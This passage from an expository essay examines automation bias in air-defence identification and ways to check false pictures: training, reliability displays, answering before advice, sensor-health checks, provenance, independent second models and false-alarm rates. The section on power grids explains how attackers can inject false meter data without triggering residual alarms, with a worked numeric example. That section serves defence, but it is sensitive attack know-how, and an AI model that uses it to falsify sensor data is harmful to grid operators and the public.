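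The training did not help students deal with wrong advice. Those who had learned that the aid could fail to report a fault watched more closely when it reported nothing, but they checked its diagnoses no better than the other students. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, people who had met false diagnoses during practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look at the system more often when the aid reported nothing. In the later life-support experiment, students who had met one wrong diagnosis early were also less likely to follow the next one.

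Each percentage for the missed faults is based on only about ten students. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes more pessimistically that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The experiments are compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, since nearly a fifth of the trained students still missed a fault.

Because the effect of practice is narrow, an air-defence crew that has practised with missing tracks may still accept a wrong label, and one that has practised with wrong labels may never suspect that the north reference is wrong. Hawley borrows the word "experiosclerosis" to describe crews who feel ready for combat because they are good at routines. Finding a planted error also becomes routine if every exercise uses the same one.

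A crew cannot detect a fully consistent false picture by studying the screen more closely, so a training exercise has to include someone outside the picture who knows the truth, such as an instructor playing a civil air traffic controller. Otherwise the crew can learn only to distrust pictures in general. The exercise also needs scenarios in which the attack on the screen is real, or a crew could pass by rejecting every picture.

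### Telling people how often the aid is wrong

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied an infantry aid that works like IFF, in which a device on the rifle sends a laser query and a friendly soldier's helmet replies. In their simulation, participants estimated the aid's reliability poorly. Those who learned the true figure relied on the aid about as much as they should have, measured by comparing how readily they fired with the best policy for an aid that reliable.

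A later experiment by the same group compared ways to display the reliability figure. A symbol that faded as reliability fell helped participants tell friends from enemies. Participants also relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both the identification and its reliability than when the display separated the two.

This remedy requires few resources, but somebody must know the true figure, and an average can hide the nights when the equipment fails. Suppose that a missing IFF reply correctly indicates a non-friendly aircraft 98% of the time when the equipment works and 50% of the time when it has failed, and that it fails on five nights in a hundred. If the crew sees the same number of missing replies every night, the average is about 96%. A crew that knew this figure would be well calibrated over the year but badly overconfident on the nights when the equipment had failed.

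Explaining why an automated aid makes mistakes can lead people to rely on it too much. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students use an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless they had been told why it might err. The explanation restored their trust and made them rely on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted.

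Such an explanation helps if people learn from it when to be suspicious. The crew that shot down the Tornado would have had a specific reason to doubt the label if they had been told that the software can mistake a jet descending towards the radar for an anti-radiation missile, but they would have had no extra way to test it.

### Answering before the advice appears

Designers can also use *cognitive forcing functions*, which make people think before they accept advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied too heavily on AI less often with these functions than when the AI only explained its recommendations. However, the designs under which people performed better tended to be the ones they trusted and liked less. The benefit went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

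In the 2025 aircraft-identification experiment, West Point cadets also gave an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, and some still switched to a wrong answer when the AI recommended it. No group saw the recommendation first, so the experiment cannot show how many errors answering first prevented.

Asking for an answer first also takes time. Ten extra seconds would hardly matter to a planner with a fixed target, but they would have used up almost a quarter of the 43 seconds that the launcher operator near Tehran had.

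The procedure could even do harm when the picture is false but self-consistent. A supervisor who forms her own view from the same false track will probably reach the same conclusion as the software. The software's advice will then look like a second opinion, although both came from the same mistake. She needs to base her first judgement on information the software has not used.

### How many meters to protect

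Research on power grids shows exactly when trusted evidence is sufficient. In *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, Bobba and colleagues showed that protecting a *basic set* of measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect the falsifications that leave no residual. A basic set has just enough meters to calculate every unknown. Protecting a meter means guarding it and its communications so that nobody can falsify its reading.

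*Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) extended the result to chosen unknowns. An attacker cannot falsify a quantity undetected if, and only if, it can be calculated from the protected meters alone.

A falsification that leaves the residual unchanged has the form a = Hc, where c is the error it causes in the estimate. The attacker cannot alter a protected meter, so its entry in a must be zero. If the protected meters determine all the unknowns, only c = 0 leaves all their readings unchanged, so the falsification causes no error in the estimate.

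In the three-meter example, the true readings are 10, 20 and their sum, 30:

| Protected meters | False readings that still agree | What the attacker can falsify |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 10, 23, 33 | x2, by any amount |
| The sum | 13, 17, 30 | x1 and x2, by opposite amounts |
| Any two | None | Neither, except within the tolerance for noise |

If only the meter that reads the sum is protected, an attacker can still falsify both unknowns, even though that meter's reading is always right. If any two meters are protected, an attacker who changes the third creates a contradiction.

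The residual test may still miss a small contradiction. If the engineers protect the first two meters and keep the alarm threshold of 1.96, an attacker can raise the third reading from 30 to 33 and shift both estimates by 1 without causing an alarm. Leaving random noise aside, the threshold limits the shift to about 1.1, whereas without protection he could choose any amount. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) likewise warns that the test can fail when false data are merely close to what the physics of the grid allows.

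Securing a basic set of meters is expensive in a large grid, because the set contains as many meters as there are unknowns, which Bi and Zhang put at up to several hundred. Engineers with less money can protect the most important quantities first, but they have to choose the meters carefully, because an attacker may still be able to falsify many quantities after they have secured many meters. Finding the cheapest choice is a hard computing problem. Bi and Zhang's approximate method took seconds on a test network of 300 nodes, where an exact method might take days.

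*A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) states that, with m meters and n unknowns, an attacker who knows H and controls at least m − n + 1 meters can always build a falsification that escapes detection. In the example, that threshold is two of the three meters, so protecting two leaves the attacker with one meter, one fewer than the threshold.

An air picture has no such matrix, but a designer can likewise check whether the crew could work out each item on the screen from sources unaffected by the error. With the misaligned launcher near Tehran, the distances between aircraft were correct but, like the protected sum, could not reveal that the directions were false. One true bearing would have been enough to reveal the error.

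Guarding against false identities takes more work, because confirming that one aircraft is an airliner does little to identify the next. Each doubtful aircraft may therefore need its own outside check.

### Showing the state of the sensors and the origin of the data

A *sensor-health display* shows the crew whether the equipment behind the picture is working. The watch on the Gettysburg could have used one for IFF. The simplest test is to query aircraft, such as the ship's own helicopter, that the crew has already identified from another source. If working equipment gets a reply from 98 friendly aircraft in 100, as in the earlier example, three known friends in a row would fail to reply only about eight times in a million. Three silences would almost certainly mean a fault in the equipment, unless the three transponders had failed for a common reason.

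This check takes no time during an attack, because the crew can do it beforehand and repeat it every few minutes. However, it can miss faults in anything it doesn't test. A helicopter's reply in an unencrypted mode does not show whether its encrypted replies work, and a launcher whose radar passes every electrical test can still have an incorrect north reference.

People also have to notice the result. The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty displayed its own failure for more than a day without the crew noticing. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* lists how conspicuous such indicators are among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation, but a conspicuous warning may not be enough. The Georgetown study by Kahn and colleagues describes a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled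 two million cars and made the alerts more prominent through a software update, but it did not provide any training. Four months later the American road-safety regulator opened a new investigation that covered the update.

*Data provenance*, a record of where each piece of information came from, can reveal copied evidence. If each label recorded its original sensor and when it was last verified, a commander could see that three hostile reports came from one radar, or that nobody had checked a target record for years. DST Group's *Building Trusted Reference Information at the Tactical Edge* (2019), from Australia's defence research organisation, proposes that users of the reference libraries behind automated identification share their assessments of how trustworthy the information is. A trust rating alone could spread from unit to unit just as a wrong label does, so each rating should include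 its own provenance.

A supervisor can use provenance to judge how far to trust the agreement on her screen and where a fresh check might help, though provenance doesn't itself contradict a false picture. It also clutters the display, and a crew with one minute to decide cannot read the history of every track.

Software can also show when sources disagree, instead of giving only a single label. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a method of combining identity evidence that allows for conflict between sources, doubt about which object a piece of evidence belongs to, and a true identity missing from the list of possibilities. The last of these would suit the "missile" of April 2003, which by Hawley's account was interference, not a missile or an aircraft. If all the sources make the same mistake,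 though, the method will detect no conflict.

### A second sensor or a second model

The officers who rejected the false missile warnings had data from sensors that relied on different physical effects, and that data did not pass through the faulty computers. A second AI model is cheaper than a second satellite and can examine every picture, but it is much less useful as a check if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

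If two models each miss 10 of every 100 false pictures and their errors are independent, the second model will catch nine of the ten that the first misses, leaving one that both miss.

Now suppose that developers trained both models on the same radar tracks, which included no jets with dead transponders descending towards a radar, and that this gap causes eight of each model's ten misses. Both models miss those eight. Each also misses two of the other 92, but rarely the same two. Together they miss about eight in 100 instead of one, and the second model catches only two of the first model's ten misses.

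This result can hold even when the models come from different companies and use different designs. A test on ordinary tracks would not reveal the problem either, because the test data may well have the same gap. Developers would need to test the models on examples collected in another way and count how often they fail on the same example, as well as how often each fails.

Separate training data would not help if the error were already in the input, as with the rotated track near Tehran.

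### Two hundred false alarms

Every check also flags some true pictures as false. If 10 of 10,000 pictures are false, a check that flags 90% of the false pictures and 2% of the true ones will flag nine false pictures and about 200 true ones. About one alarm in 23 will be correct.

The 90% detection rate is generous. If all ten false pictures are fully self-consistent, a consistency check is no more likely to flag them than true ones. It would still raise about 200 alarms, but these would include, on average, only 0.2 false pictures. Only a check that uses outside information could catch close to nine of the ten.

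Two checks can do much better than one, depending on how a crew combines them and on whether they fail independently:

| Arrangement | False pictures caught, of 10 | True pictures flagged, of 9,990 | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Two independent checks, alarm if either flags the picture | 9.9 | 396 | 2% |
| Two independent checks, alarm only if both flag it | 8.1 | 4 | 67% |
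| Two checks that always make the same errors | 9 | 200 | 4% |

Requiring both checks to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but misses about one false picture in ten. The crew can limit the second check, a telephone call to a controller, to the 209 pictures that the first check flagged. The second check adds nothing if it makes the same errors as the first.

A crew with only one check will probably stop trusting its alarms, because there is about a 41% chance that the first 20 will all be false. Parasuraman and Riley write that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect automation, often because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the real event is. Most of Smith's airline pilots also neglected the false collision warnings. If a crew ignores half the alarms at random, the check catches between four and five false pictures instead of nine.

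A check that raises no alarm can also mislead a crew. After the check has passed a picture, the chance that it is false falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,800, and a crew could sensibly relax. But if the check cannot detect the kind of false picture that occurs, the chance is still about 1 in 1,000, and the crew would be wrong to relax. Staff who expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence may have made this mistake.

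During an attack, the more serious objection is response time. Suppose each alarm leads to a one-minute telephone call. In peacetime, 209 calls over 10,000 pictures are a nuisance. In battle, the check will also flag 2% of the real missiles, and a cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 15 kilometres during the call, about the full range of the launcher near Tehran.

Most tracks never lead to a shot, so a crew could reserve the check for tracks it is about to engage, because errors are far more common among them. In 2003, two of the 11 Patriot engagements were against friendly aircraft. With the same assumed rates, checking before each engagement would have flagged an average of 1.8 of the two friendly aircraft and 0.18 of the nine missiles, so about nine in ten alarms would have been real.

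Eleven engagements are too few to establish a rate for another war, and no Patriot crew had a check that good. The check would also delay the crew at the worst moment, in the last minute before firing. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have used such a check only if they had a direct link, instead of a voice relay, to someone who already knew where the returning aircraft were.
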